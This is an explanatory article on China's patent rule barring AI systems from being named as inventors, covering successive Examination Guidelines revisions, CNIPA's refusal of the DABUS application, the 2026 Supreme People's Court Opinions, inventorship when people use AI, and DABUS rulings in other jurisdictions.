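# CNIPA's Rule That an AI System Cannot Be Named as a Patent Inventor

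## What does CNIPA's rule say, and how has it changed?

The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which examines and grants patents in China, accepts only natural persons (human beings) as inventors on a patent application. It forbids applicants to list an AI system as an inventor.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the owner must publish a description that lets others in the field carry out the invention. The application form asks for both an inventor and an applicant, and CNIPA's rule on AI names concerns the inventor. Chinese law defines an inventor as a person who made a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention. The applicant is the person or organisation that files for the patent and will own it if CNIPA grants it. When an engineer invents something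 at work, the engineer is usually the inventor and the employer the applicant. A company can therefore apply for and own a patent, but it cannot be the inventor.

CNIPA examines an application for an invention patent in two stages. In preliminary examination, it mostly checks the paperwork, and in substantive examination, it assesses whether the invention is new and inventive enough for a patent. CNIPA's *《专利审查指南修改草案（征求意见稿）》修改对照表*, a table comparing the 2010 text with an earlier draft revision, describes preliminary examination as a review of the documents' form and a search for obvious defects of substance. The inventor rule is part of preliminary examination, which affects how CNIPA enforces it.

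### Where the rule sits

Three layers of rules govern the form, and each must be consistent with the one above it. The Patent Law, which the national legislature passes, is at the top. The Implementing Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. The State Council amended them in *国务院关于修改《中华人民共和国专利法实施细则》的决定* (2023), an order that Premier Li Qiang signed on 11 December 2023 and took effect on 20 January 2024. Rule 14 of the Regulations (Rule 13 before that amendment) defines an inventor.

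The Examination Guidelines are the lowest layer. CNIPA issues them by its own order, and its examiners must follow them. China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025) compares them, roughly, to the manual that US patent examiners use. The bar on naming an AI system as an inventor appears only in the Guidelines, in Part I, Chapter 1, Section 4.1.2. That section opens by restating Rule 14, and its second paragraph sets out what an applicant may and may not write on the form.

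### Three versions of Section 4.1.2

The Guidelines that took effect on 1 February 2010 already required an inventor to be an individual. Applicants could not enter an organisation or a group, and the Guidelines gave "XX research group" as an example. The rule was meant to stop applicants from naming a laboratory or project team in place of the people who had done the work, and the section did not mention AI.

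CNIPA added AI to the rule in Order No. 78. It published the revised Guidelines on 21 December 2023, according to its official commentary *《专利审查指南》（2023）修改解读（三）* (2024), and they took effect on the same day as the amended Regulations. The revision added "names of artificial intelligence" to the list of forbidden entries, alongside organisations and groups, and gave "Artificial Intelligence XX" as a second example. *人工智能辅助发明的专利保护（一）* (吴, 闻 and 郑, 2024), an article for the law firm Han Kun, described this revision as the first to mention AI and expressly deny that it can be an inventor.

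CNIPA's *《专利审查指南》（2023）修改解读（一）* (2024), a commentary on the part of the Guidelines that contains the inventor rule, covers new rules on priority claims, gene-sequence listings and the length of invention titles, but does not discuss the inventor rule. CNIPA gave a reason for the rule in December 2024 in *常见问题解答* (2024), its answers to common questions about its trial guidance on AI-related applications. China's Civil Code recognises natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations as holders of rights and duties. AI is not among them, so in CNIPA's view it cannot hold intellectual property rights.

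Order No. 84 followed two years later and is a broader rewrite of the section.

| Version | In force | Who may appear as inventor | What examiners check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines before Order No. 78 | 1 February 2010 to 19 January 2024 | An individual. No organisation or group. | Examiners do not check whether the named inventor meets the legal definition. |
| Order No. 78 | 20 January 2024 to 31 December 2025 | An individual. No organisation, group or AI name. | No change. |
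| Order No. 84 | From 1 January 2026 | An individual "(i.e. a natural person)". No organisation, group or AI name. No false inventors. True identity details for every inventor. | Examiners generally do not check, unless evidence shows that the named inventor does not meet the definition. |

CNIPA has changed this section twice in quick succession and may change it again. It published the 2026 revision as a public draft about six months before issuing the final order, so a further change would probably appear first as a consultation notice on its website. Anyone relying on the 2026 wording can check there for a later draft or order.

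### What Order No. 84 changed

CNIPA approved the order at an internal meeting on 18 September 2025 and issued it on 10 November. The full text, CNIPA's *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025), repeats the bar on AI names in Section 4.1.2 word for word and adds new wording only to the surrounding text.

The smallest change is the addition of "i.e. a natural person" in brackets after 个人, the ordinary Chinese word for an individual. This doesn't change any outcome, since entering an AI name was already forbidden, but it rules out the argument that a machine might be an "individual" in some looser sense. It also matches the section's wording to that of the Civil Code, which CNIPA had relied on in its answers to common questions.

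Applicants must also now give identity information for all the inventors and ensure that it is true. The order does not define identity information. Still, the requirement makes it harder to list a false inventor, because no true identity information exists for a made-up name or for a machine's name presented as a person's.

In the first paragraph of the section, a new sentence forbids applicants to enter false inventors. CNIPA changed what examiners do at the same time. *「専利審査指南」修正対照表* (2025), a Japanese translation by the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), shows the two versions side by side. Under Order No. 78, examiners did not check whether the person on the form met the definition in Rule 14. Under Order No. 84, they still "generally" do not check, unless evidence shows that the person does not meet it.

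The change gives examiners a little more room to question inventorship. CNIPA has removed the flat statement that they do not check it, but has not told them to investigate, and they will ordinarily go on accepting what the form says. The order leaves open what counts as evidence and who has to supply it. A complaint from a colleague whom the applicant left out would presumably be enough, and an admission in the application itself might be too.

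The new sentence also carries no penalty of its own. The most likely sanction comes from the amended Regulations, which rank above it. Linda Liu & Partners' *Noteworthy Points in the Rules for the Implementation of China's Patent Law* notes that these made a breach of good faith a reason to reject an application at either stage of examination. Knowingly naming a false inventor looks like such a breach, though Section 4.1.2 does not link the two.

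The last relevant change is in Section 4.1.6, a neighbouring provision on patent agencies, the firms that file applications for clients. An agency must now verify the applicant's identity information and contact details. CNIPA's April 2025 draft, in *《专利审查指南修改草案（征求意见稿）》修改对照表* (2025), would also have required agencies to ensure that the inventors' identity details were true and valid, but the final order limits the duty to the applicant's details. The applicant, who has the most to gain from false inventor details, seems to be responsible for their accuracy.

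### Was the 2026 change about AI?

CNIPA put its draft amendments to the Patent Examination Guidelines out for comment from 30 April to 15 June 2025. The notice, *关于就《专利审查指南修改草案（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), mentions new fields of technology and reasonable requests from innovators. In Section 4.1.2, though, the draft made only one change, requiring identity information for all inventors. CNIPA added the ban on false inventors, the exception for evidence and the natural-person gloss between the draft and the final order. CNIPA says it took comments into account during that time, but doesn't say which ones led to these additions.

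CNIPA published its official explanation of the order on 4 December 2025, according to the law firm Kangxin's news item *国家知識産権局、改正特許審査指南を公式解説 2026年1月施行へ* (2025). The full text is in *知识产权南湖快讯* (2025), the newsletter of 中南财经政法大学知识产权研究中心, a university research centre on intellectual property. The explanation's long section on AI covers the ethics of data collection and automated decisions, the test for inventiveness, and how fully an applicant must describe a model. CNIPA places all of these changes in a different part of the Guidelines, Part II, Chapter 9.

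The inventor changes come much later in the explanation, among the paperwork rules. There CNIPA describes them as requirements that inventors and their details be genuine, alongside the agencies' new duty to verify, and says one purpose is to regulate patent agencies and attorneys. Its overview adds the aim of keeping order in patent filing. CNIPA does not mention AI in either place. Its shorter statement of reasons, translated in JETRO's *「専利審査指南」の改正に関する説明* (2025), covers AI ethics but not the inventor rule.

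Much of what Osha and Zhong credit to the 2026 order in *中国国家知识产权局新修改《专利审查指南》将于2026年1月1日起施行* is older than that order. In their view, the new provisions respond to the challenge that AI poses to the naming of inventors and establish the principle that an inventor must be a natural person. But Order No. 78 had barred AI names two years before, and the ban on group names goes back further still.

They do have a point about the gloss in brackets. It does nothing to stop people from falsely naming someone who contributed nothing to an invention, because that person is still a natural person. It excludes only non-human entries, and the section goes on to list an organisation, a group and an AI system. CNIPA was certainly aware of the question by then, since the contents page of its trial guidance, *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）* (2024), lists who qualifies as an inventor among the current legal issues. The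 fairest reading is that CNIPA revised the section to deal with false naming by people and tidied up the wording on non-human inventors at the same time.

### What happens to a form that names an AI system

If an applicant writes "Artificial Intelligence XX" in the inventor's box, Section 4.1.2 directs the examiner handling the preliminary examination to send the applicant a notice of correction. The examiner can see the error from the entry alone and does not need to ask how the invention came about. The instruction to send a notice is older than the bar on AI names, and Order No. 84 did not change it.

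The applicant then has until the deadline in the notice to name a human inventor or argue that the entry should stand. If the applicant doesn't reply, CNIPA treats the application as withdrawn. If the applicant replies but keeps the AI system's name, CNIPA can refuse the application, though under the Guidelines the examiner first sends a second notice if the defect is one of form. The applicant can ask a CNIPA panel to review the refusal, which is called reexamination, and can challenge the panel's decision in court.

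An applicant with a genuine human inventor can fix the problem by changing the inventor entry. An applicant who maintains that no human made a creative contribution has a harder problem, because CNIPA forbids naming the AI system and, since January 2026, has also forbidden naming a person who contributed nothing.

CNIPA can catch an AI system named as inventor much more easily than a person wrongly named as one. An examiner can spot "Artificial Intelligence XX" at a glance, but a human name will normally pass unless someone produces evidence against it.

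## Why did CNIPA refuse the DABUS application?

CNIPA refused the application because Stephen Thaler, who filed it, asked to register an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor. A CNIPA panel upheld the refusal in January 2024, holding that an inventor must be a natural person. Thaler challenged that decision in court.

### What DABUS is and what Thaler says it invented

Thaler developed and owns DABUS, which stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", according to an order of the Indian Patent Office (2026) on his application there. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, describes the system in its survey of the law, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026). The description comes from Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's legal team.

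In its simplest form, DABUS consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn from data by adjusting the strength of their internal connections. After training, the first network disturbs its own connections, which partly corrupts what it has learned and produces variations on the original material. The second network compares these variations with the training data to measure how new they are, and evaluates how well they might work. It can also increase or reduce the disturbance in the first network. A larger version links thousands of networks, each representing a concept such as warmth or enjoyment, and combines simple ideas into complex ones.

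Thaler credits DABUS with two inventions. One is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, so that a pit on one side forms a bulge on the other. Several containers can lock together, and the shape improves grip and heat transfer. The other is an emergency light that pulses about four times a second, in a pattern meant to stand out from competing lights. According to Abbott, DABUS was told only to look out for things that could prevent death, not to invent an emergency light. WIPO reports all this as an allegation, but none of the panel's grounds depends on whether it is true.

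### How the application reached China

Thaler first applied in the United Kingdom and at the European Patent Office in late 2018. On 17 September 2019 he combined the two inventions in international application PCT/IB2019/057809 under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant file once and then seek patents in many countries. Each country decides for itself whether to grant one. Thaler named DABUS as the inventor and added that an AI had generated the invention autonomously.

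WIPO, which administers the treaty, processed the application normally, but in doing so it did not rule that a machine can be an inventor. Under Article 4(4), even omitting the inventor's name has no consequence in a country that lets applicants supply it later. National and regional offices therefore had to decide the question. Thaler pursued the application in 18 jurisdictions, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which runs the campaign behind it. The Chinese application number is CN201980006158.0.

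A CNIPA examiner refused the DABUS application. Thaler asked for reexamination, and when the panel upheld the refusal, he sued in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court in case (2024)京73行初6353. The Artificial Inventor Project listed the suit as pending on 6 March 2026. ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule* still described it as pending in September 2026, but relied on the project's list. WIPO's survey, dated 26 August 2026, mentions the suit but no outcome. No judgment under that case number appears to have been published.

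### The panel's three grounds

China's summary of the decision, which WIPO reproduces, gives three grounds:

1. The patent office identifies the inventor in order to settle who holds the rights in the invention.
2. The inventor must be a civil subject, meaning someone who can hold rights and duties under civil law.
3. The inventor referred to in the Patent Law and the Implementing Regulations must be a natural person.

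The panel began with the purpose of naming an inventor because the Patent Law gives inventors several rights. Under Article 6, the inventor has the right to apply for a patent unless the invention was part of the inventor's job. In that case the right belongs to the employer, who must reward the inventor once CNIPA grants the patent. Article 16 entitles the inventor to credit in the patent documents in either case. DABUS cannot apply for a patent, receive a reward or claim credit, so if it is the only inventor, nobody holds these rights.

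Accounts differ on which civil statute the panel cited. WIPO's English text refers to the "General Principles of the Civil Law", the usual English name of a 1986 statute. WIPO's Chinese version uses that statute's Chinese title, 民法通则, but it was translated from the English, so it isn't independent evidence. Asia IP's *AIPPI 2024* (2024), a report from a conference in Hangzhou, refers to the "General Provisions of Civil Law" and lists the same three kinds of rights-holder as the Civil Code. That list also appears in the 2017 General Provisions (民法总则). The Code replaced both the 1986 and 2017 statutes in 2021. The 1986 statute does not have the same three categories, so the panel more likely cited one of the later texts. The discrepancy doesn't affect the DABUS case, because none of these laws treats a machine as a civil subject.

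The panel based its decision on the basic principles of civil law and the purpose of the inventor system, according to the abstract in *Inventorship of AI-generated Inventions* (2024), an overview by the IP5 Offices (the patent offices of Europe, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States). The panel doesn't seem to have relied on the Guidelines' bar on AI names, which took effect in the same month as the decision. Neither the abstract nor China's summary for WIPO mentions the Guidelines.

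CNIPA could have refused the application even without the new wording. An article on Mondaq had already concluded from the older word "individual" that non-humans could not be inventors. CNIPA had proposed the bar on AI inventors some years before adopting it, in a November 2020 draft, as the National Law Review reported. By then, the US patent office had already turned down DABUS.

CNIPA has kept to the civil-subject argument since then. In its trial guidance, it also applied the argument to inventions with several inventors (DLA Piper, 2025), so an applicant cannot list an AI system as a joint inventor with a human.

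### Why must the inventor be human?

Companies are also civil subjects, so a rule requiring only that an inventor be a civil subject would exclude DABUS but allow a company. The panel needed another premise to conclude that an inventor must be a natural person, and the published summaries do not include one.

Rule 14 is the most obvious possible reason for the refusal, because it requires an inventor to make a creative contribution. In the text CNIPA sent to WIPO, the rule also excludes anyone who only organised the work, provided access to equipment and materials, or did other auxiliary work. These are the things a company itself does, while its staff make the creative contribution.

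The Patent Law also treats the inventor and the employer as separate parties. An employer that owns a patent has to reward the inventor, which would make little sense if the employer could be the inventor and owe the reward to itself.

If anything, a comparison with copyright law helps CNIPA. Abbott has pointed out that US copyright law allows companies to be authors, and Thaler made a similar argument before Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court. For some works, China's Copyright Law also treats an organisation as the author. But the legislature wrote an express rule for this, with its own conditions, and the Patent Law has no equivalent for inventors.

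Taiwan's Supreme Administrative Court used a different premise in its DABUS case, treating the right to be named as a personality right, which protects a person's identity and dignity. The ruling doesn't bind courts in mainland China, and the premise alone would not be enough there because the Civil Code gives companies some personality rights, including rights to their name and reputation. CNIPA would still have to explain why only humans can be credited with an invention, and it would probably rely again on the creative work that Rule 14 requires.

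The panel's conclusion is therefore better supported than the summary of its reasoning. The need to hold rights excludes DABUS, while Rule 14 and the separate roles of inventor and employer exclude companies. The creative-contribution test would not exclude DABUS by itself, because Thaler says DABUS made a creative contribution. CNIPA's case against naming an AI system therefore depends on the claim that an inventor must be able to hold rights.

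### The case for naming the machine

Thaler and Abbott reject that claim. They agree that DABUS is not a legal person and can't own anything. In their view, naming an inventor records a fact about where the invention came from, and who owns it is a separate matter. Employers, not inventors, own most patents. They argue that a human who had done what DABUS did would have been the sole inventor, at least under US and UK law.

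Rule 14 gives this argument some support, since it defines an inventor by what the inventor did. But Chinese law also gives inventors rights. Even an employee who will never own the patent has a right to credit and a reward. Thaler would have to persuade the court that something unable to hold any of those rights can still be an inventor.

The Artificial Inventor Project also argues that naming Thaler would have been dishonest, because he would have taken credit for work that he says he did not do. It calls this unfair to human inventors, and notes that misstating inventorship can be a crime in the United States and Canada. The argument has been stronger in China since January 2026, when CNIPA banned false inventors. But it is only a reason not to name the wrong human. If no human made a creative contribution, CNIPA can still refuse the application because it has no inventor the law recognises.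 Thaler's account of his own role is also open to dispute, as a Swiss court has since found that he did enough to be the inventor under Swiss law.

Thaler bases his claim to own an invention made by DABUS on accession, the principle that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calves, and the owner of a 3D printer owns the objects it prints. An invention is harder to fit into this principle because it isn't a physical object, and the exclusive right to it exists only on the terms set by a patent statute. The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's argument, holding that accession does not apply to intangible property. China's Patent Law gives the original right to apply to the inventor or the inventor's employer, and does not mention the owner of a machine. Even if accession did apply, it would only make Thaler the owner of the invention, and DABUS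 would still not qualify as its inventor.

Abbott's broader argument is that patents on AI-generated inventions, like other patents, would encourage people to invent, to publish what they might otherwise keep secret, and to bring products to market. In medicine, for example, most of the cost comes from clinical trials after the discovery, and a company may not pay for them without a patent. This is a serious reason to protect such inventions in some way, but it doesn't show that the machine must be named as the inventor. A legislature could give the patent to the system's user or owner instead.

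A legislature might also want to give AI inventions different protection from an ordinary patent. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court told Thaler that lawmakers should decide whether AI inventions deserve protection, and whether that protection should match a patent designed for human inventors. It held that courts could not settle this by reinterpreting the existing law. The same argument could be made in China, where the panel was applying a statute and had no power to design a new kind of patent.

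### Do CNIPA's Guidelines bind the court?

CNIPA's examiners must follow the Guidelines, but the Beijing court has more freedom. Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, courts decide challenges to official decisions on the basis of laws and administrative regulations, and treat the rules of government departments as a reference. The Patent Law and the State Council's Implementing Regulations therefore bind the court. The Guidelines are CNIPA's own rules, so the court can decline to apply a provision that conflicts with the higher law.

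In Taiwan, Thaler complained that the patent office's guidelines added a limit that the statute did not contain. He could make a similar argument in Beijing, since Rule 14 refers only to a "person" (人), while the words "individual" and "artificial intelligence" appear in the Guidelines.

He would gain little from it, though, because the panel seems to have based its decision on the Patent Law, the Regulations and civil law. Even if the court ignored the Guidelines, it would still have to decide whether something that cannot hold rights can be an inventor under those texts. The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of 2026, which ip fray describes as reinforcing the human-inventor rule, make a ruling in Thaler's favour even less likely. If he did win, the court would normally annul the panel's decision and order CNIPA to make a new one, so the judgment itself would not give him a patent.

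## Who is the inventor when a person has used AI?

Under Chinese law, a person who uses AI to develop an invention is its inventor if they made a creative contribution to its substantive features. If nobody did, the applicant has no one to name as the inventor. CNIPA took this position in its trial guidance of 31 December 2024, and the Supreme People's Court took a similar one in September 2026. Neither has said how much a person must contribute, so the answer for most real projects depends on a rule written for human teams.

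### Four types of AI-related application

In the trial guidance, CNIPA sorts AI-related applications into four types by the role AI plays. In two of them, AI is part of the invention. In the other two, AI either helped make the invention or made it alone, and the invention itself need not contain any AI.

| Type of application | CNIPA's example | Who can be the inventor |
|---|---|---|
| An AI algorithm or model | An improvement in how a model is compressed or trained | The person who made a creative contribution |
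| AI applied to a function or field | An electron microscope that uses AI to sharpen images | The person who made a creative contribution |
| AI-assisted invention | A new drug compound, found after using AI to identify binding sites on a protein | A natural person who made a creative contribution |
| AI-generated invention | A food container that AI designed by itself | Not the AI system. CNIPA suggests nobody else. |

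CNIPA compares AI's role in an AI-assisted invention to that of an information processor or a drawing tool. In the drug example, AI identifies where a molecule could attach to a protein, an early step towards a drug. The food container resembles one of the two inventions in the DABUS application, although CNIPA does not mention that case in the guidance.

In its answers to common questions, CNIPA classes an invention as AI-assisted rather than AI-generated if a natural person made a "substantive" contribution. To be the inventor, however, a person must have made a "creative" contribution, and CNIPA does not explain whether the two are the same. Yu and Yang (2025), in *Outline of Patent Applications for AI-related Inventions in China*, summarise the rules for all four types without suggesting a threshold for either. Skilled but routine testing might be substantive without being creative, in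 which case an invention could count as AI-assisted and still have no inventor. The creative-contribution test should then prevail, because it comes from the Implementing Regulations.

The guidance cannot change that test. In an explanatory note, CNIPA describes the guidance as an interpretation of policy within existing patent law, meant to help applicants understand examination. CNIPA published a draft on 6 December 2024 and allowed only one week for comments, according to the National Law Review's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Issues Guidelines for Patent Applications* (2025). CNIPA bases its refusal to accept AI as an inventor on China's "current" law, so it has not ruled out the legislature changing the rule.

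### What counts as a creative contribution?

Rule 14 excludes people as inventors if they only organised the work, provided resources or did auxiliary tasks. In a project that uses AI, this would exclude a manager who approves the budget, an IT department that provides computing power, and a technician who runs standard tests on instructions. It would probably also exclude a company that only supplies a general-purpose AI model. Any of these people could still qualify by doing more, for example if the manager suggests the solution to a technical problem.

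The Regulations do not define "creative" or "substantive features", and Chinese courts had published little on either. Wang (2026), in *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Public Decision Defining China's Inventorship Standard*, describes the judgment that changed this, (2023) Zui Gao Fa Zhi Min Zhong No. 2911. The case concerned a patent on using proxalutamide, a drug that blocks the body's receptor for male hormones, to treat COVID-19, and did not involve AI.

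### The proxalutamide judgment

In early February 2020, Dr Guo, a critical care specialist at a university-affiliated hospital, suggested that drugs of this kind might block infection and reduce severe inflammation. On 8 February, he and his team shared research materials with the company that owned proxalutamide. They also provided technical protocols and guided the design of clinical trials, but there was no written collaboration agreement. The company later applied for a patent on the new use and did not list Guo as an inventor.

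The dispute depended partly on the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. Claims 1 to 4 covered treatment of the original, or wild-type, virus. CNIPA objected that this use was not new because an article had already disclosed it. On 16 September 2022 the company replied that the article should not count, since Chinese law allows a grace period for some disclosures made in the public interest during an emergency. CNIPA received a request on 24 September to suspend the procedure because of the inventorship dispute. The company knew about the request, and on 10 October it deleted the four claims.

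The remaining claims covered only variants of the virus. The company argued that only the variant-specific use was inventive, which would have left Guo's original idea outside the patent. Wang thinks the grace-period argument had a good chance of succeeding, so the deletion is hard to explain as an ordinary concession to the examiner. The trial court found that the company deleted the claims to evade Guo's contribution, in breach of good faith.

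The Supreme People's Court agreed and confirmed Guo as an inventor. It ordered the company to correct the patent record within 30 days, publish a correction on its website and social media for 30 days, and pay the costs.

The court viewed inventing as a process of repeated steps that begins when someone finds a technical problem and proposes an idea for solving it. Both can be creative contributions, even if other people do much of the later work. Proxalutamide was a known compound, so the invention lay in its new medical use. Guo had proposed that use, and the company could not show that it had found the use independently. The court treated the use against variants as a continuation of the same idea.

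The court also separated inventorship from inventive step, the requirement that an invention go beyond what was obvious from earlier technology. The Patent Law uses the phrase "substantive features" in that test too, but the court held that it means something different there. An examiner assesses inventive step by comparing the invention with earlier technology, while a court identifies the inventors by looking at what each person did while making it. Guo could therefore be an inventor without supplying the feature that distinguished the surviving claims from the article.

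The judgment can be applied to AI only by inference, but it seems to favour people who use AI. A researcher who finds a problem and proposes a specific way to solve it might be an inventor even if an AI system works out most of the details, including the one that makes the result non-obvious.

But Guo identified a class of drugs, a disease and a way the drugs might work, which is much more than a goal. Someone who asks an AI system for "a treatment for COVID-19" has proposed nothing comparable. If the system produces the central idea, the user cannot rely on the court's emphasis on an invention's starting point. Chinese courts are not formally bound by earlier judgments as English and US courts are, but lower courts are unlikely to ignore this one.

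### What did the 2026 Opinions add?

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its Opinions on AI disputes. According to the court's official release, the Opinions have 24 articles in five parts, and Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property. Patents are the third of the five subjects in that part, so the patent provision is probably Article 14.

According to *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026), courts should recognise a natural person who used AI to complete an invention as its inventor if that person made a creative contribution to its substantive features. Courts should also treat an AI-related invention as eligible for patent protection if it solves a technical problem by technical means that follow the laws of nature, and achieves a technical effect, unless it breaks the law, offends social morality or harms the public interest, or no natural person made a substantive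 contribution to it. The patent's description must be full enough for an ordinary specialist to carry out the invention.

The sentence about inventors confirms that using AI does not disqualify a person from being an inventor, but otherwise adds little to Rule 14. People's Court Daily, the court's newspaper, repeats that sentence in its summary of the Opinions but leaves out the exceptions.

CNIPA had only refused to accept an AI system as inventor. The Opinions' exception for inventions without a human contribution goes further, because it lets a court hold that the invention itself is outside patent protection. This could matter after CNIPA has granted a patent. Unprotectable subject matter is a ground for invalidation, but, as Wang notes, leaving out a rightful inventor is not a ground by itself. A competitor might therefore attack a patent by proving that no human made a substantive contribution,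 whoever is named as inventor.

The argument could still fail. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a judicial policy document with considerable practical authority, but they are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation and do not create new law. The Patent Law defines an invention as a new technical solution and does not expressly require a human to have produced it, so a court would have to find that requirement elsewhere in existing law. ip fray expects litigation over how much human contribution is enough.

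### A chemist and 1,000 compounds

Suppose a chemist sets a problem, an AI system proposes 1,000 compounds, and the chemist selects ten and tests them. One works, and the chemist's employer applies for a patent on it. No published Chinese decision seems to deal with facts like these, which fall between CNIPA's two examples. The system did more than identify a binding site, because it produced the compound. But a person set the task and chose among the results, which was not the case with the food container.

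The chemist has the strongest claim if they also discovered the problem. For example, the chemist might find that a little-studied protein helps tumours resist treatment, propose blocking a particular site on it, and work out what properties a suitable molecule would need. After the tests, the chemist might alter the best compound to make it less toxic. This chemist is an inventor on almost any reading of Rule 14.

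If the chemist does not alter the compound, the argument for naming them as an inventor is a little weaker. The chemist still found the problem and proposed the concept, the same contributions that helped Guo. But Guo's case concerned a new use for a known drug. With a new compound, an opponent could argue that the molecule's structure is the substantive feature and that the AI system produced it. The chemist would probably still qualify as an inventor, because the Supreme People's Court considered the whole process of invention and not just the final claims.

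Suppose many laboratories are already trying to block the same protein, and the chemist only asks the system for molecules that might do it. The chemist's claim to inventorship then depends mainly on the choice of ten compounds. That choice could be creative if the chemist rejects the highest-ranked candidates for good chemical reasons and sees promise in one that the system ranked low. Taking the first ten from the system's list would add very little to the claim. Running standard tests would not add much either, since a technician could do that as auxiliary work. The chemist would have a better claim if they noticed something unexpected in the results and redesigned the compound to exploit it.

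Suppose a manager with no training in chemistry asks an AI system for a profitable new painkiller. The system selects a biological target, generates and ranks the compounds, and controls the laboratory equipment that makes and tests them. The manager pays for everything and approves the final compound. Rule 14 excludes people who only organise the work or provide resources, so the manager is not an inventor. If nobody else made a creative contribution, the painkiller is an AI-generated invention.

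The hours and money a person spends do not by themselves make that person an inventor. One specific idea at the start may count for more than months of routine testing, but the employer may have to prove who had it. Wang advises companies to keep written records of creative contributions. For work with AI, useful records would include the prompts, the system's output, and the chemist's reasons for choosing some compounds over others.

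### What happens to an AI-generated invention?

An AI-generated invention cannot properly be patented in China because the applicant has no one to name as inventor. The owner of the system can still use the invention, keep it secret, or publish it so that nobody else can patent it.

The owner may be tempted to name a person anyway, because the patent could be valuable and examiners generally accept the inventor named on the form unless evidence contradicts it. Someone will usually have written the prompt or checked the results, and the owner can present that person as having done more. That person may also benefit. According to Wang, an employer with no agreement or internal policy on rewards owes the inventor at least 4,000 yuan after an invention patent is granted.

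Other people will also find it hard to expose the false name. In the proxalutamide case, the company had left out a real person who wanted recognition, but an AI-generated invention has no overlooked human inventor to complain. A competitor might want to challenge the patent, but the company holds the prompts and logs that would prove the AI generated the invention. An employee who knows what happened may be the most likely source of evidence.

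Naming a false inventor still carries some risk. Besides the ban on doing so that began in 2026, the amended Implementing Regulations make a breach of good faith a ground for invalidating a patent and allow a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The applicant could lose the patent years later, after investing in the product.

In December 2023, CNIPA issued Order No. 77, its rules on irregular patent applications, which took effect on 20 January 2024. The order lists kinds of application that CNIPA treats as abusive, including those whose content consists mainly of material generated at random with computer technology. This does not cover every AI-generated invention. For example, an AI system that searches for molecules to fit a particular protein is not producing them at random in the ordinary sense, even if its method involves some randomness.

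This rule seems to be aimed at people who file large numbers of worthless applications. An employer that applied for patents on hundreds of the 1,000 compounds without testing them would be at greater risk under it than one that applied for the compound that worked. The order's list also includes false changes of inventor, and multiple applications from someone who did no real research and cannot reasonably explain them. When CNIPA suspects an irregular application, it can ask the applicant for supporting evidence and an explanation, including of how the invention came about.

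### CNIPA's plans to revise the guidance

CNIPA may change its approach to AI-generated inventions. At a press conference on 29 July 2026, its deputy head Rui Wenbiao announced that CNIPA would study whether AI output can be patented, who may apply, and what patents should protect. 宋 (2026) reports in *我国将研究AI生成物专利保护，完善新兴产业专利审查标准* that CNIPA will also revise the trial guidance "at an appropriate time", but Rui gave no date.

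Rui's list mentions the applicant but not the inventor. This may just be shorthand, but it leaves room for a system in which a company could patent AI output without naming an inventor. CNIPA could not introduce such a system through guidance that only interprets existing law. The State Council would at least have to amend the Implementing Regulations, and the legislature would probably have to amend the Patent Law's rule on who may apply. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the government calls for work on rules about the wider question of who owns AI output.

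The Supreme People's Court published its exception for inventions without a human contribution less than six weeks after Rui's announcement. CNIPA does not appear to have revised the trial guidance since then. In December 2026 CNIPA issued separate guidance on patents for inventions that combine AI with brain–computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system directly to outside devices. That guidance covers ethics, animal varieties, diagnosis and treatment, surgery, and how fully an applicant must describe the invention, but not inventorship.

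## How does China's position compare with DABUS rulings elsewhere?

China's refusal matches almost every reasoned decision on DABUS. The only court to let Thaler name the AI system as inventor was in Australia, and a higher court reversed that judgment. Courts disagree more about whether he can name himself instead. They also differ on how much a person must contribute, and the United States seems to require more than China does.

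### Where the applications stand

| Jurisdiction | Date | Deciding body | Main ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | January 2024 | CNIPA reexamination panel | An inventor must be a civil subject and a natural person | Court challenge apparently still pending |
| United States | August 2022 | Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual" | Final. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023 |
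| United Kingdom | December 2023 | Supreme Court | An inventor is a person who actually devised the invention | Final. Thaler's attempt to name himself failed in September 2025 |
| EPO | December 2021 and February 2026 | Boards of Appeal | An inventor must have legal capacity. In 2026, Thaler's statements contradicted his form | Both appeals dismissed |
| Germany | June 2024 | Federal Court of Justice | Only a natural person, but Thaler may name himself | Back at the patent office for examination |
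| Switzerland | June 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Only a natural person, and Thaler qualifies | Examination to continue with Thaler as inventor |
| Japan | January 2025 | Intellectual Property High Court | Patents cover only inventions made by a natural person | Final. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in March 2026 |
| Australia | April 2022 | Full Federal Court | An invention must come from a human mind | Final. High Court declined to hear an appeal |
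| South Africa | July 2021 | Patent office | No published reasons | Patent granted, naming DABUS |

WIPO's August 2026 survey covers most of these outcomes. It also records that Canada's Commissioner of Patents refused the application in June 2025, that Thaler had appealed to the Federal Court by December, and that a Tel Aviv court upheld Israel's refusal on 31 December 2025. The Indian Patent Office ruled against Thaler in April 2026, and his South Korean case, which he lost in the Seoul High Court in May 2024, was still under appeal in March 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project.

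The European Patent Office (EPO) is separate from the European Union. It works under the European Patent Convention, a treaty whose members include the United Kingdom and Switzerland. An applicant can apply through the EPO or directly to a national office. Thaler did both, so he could lose at the EPO and still succeed in Germany.

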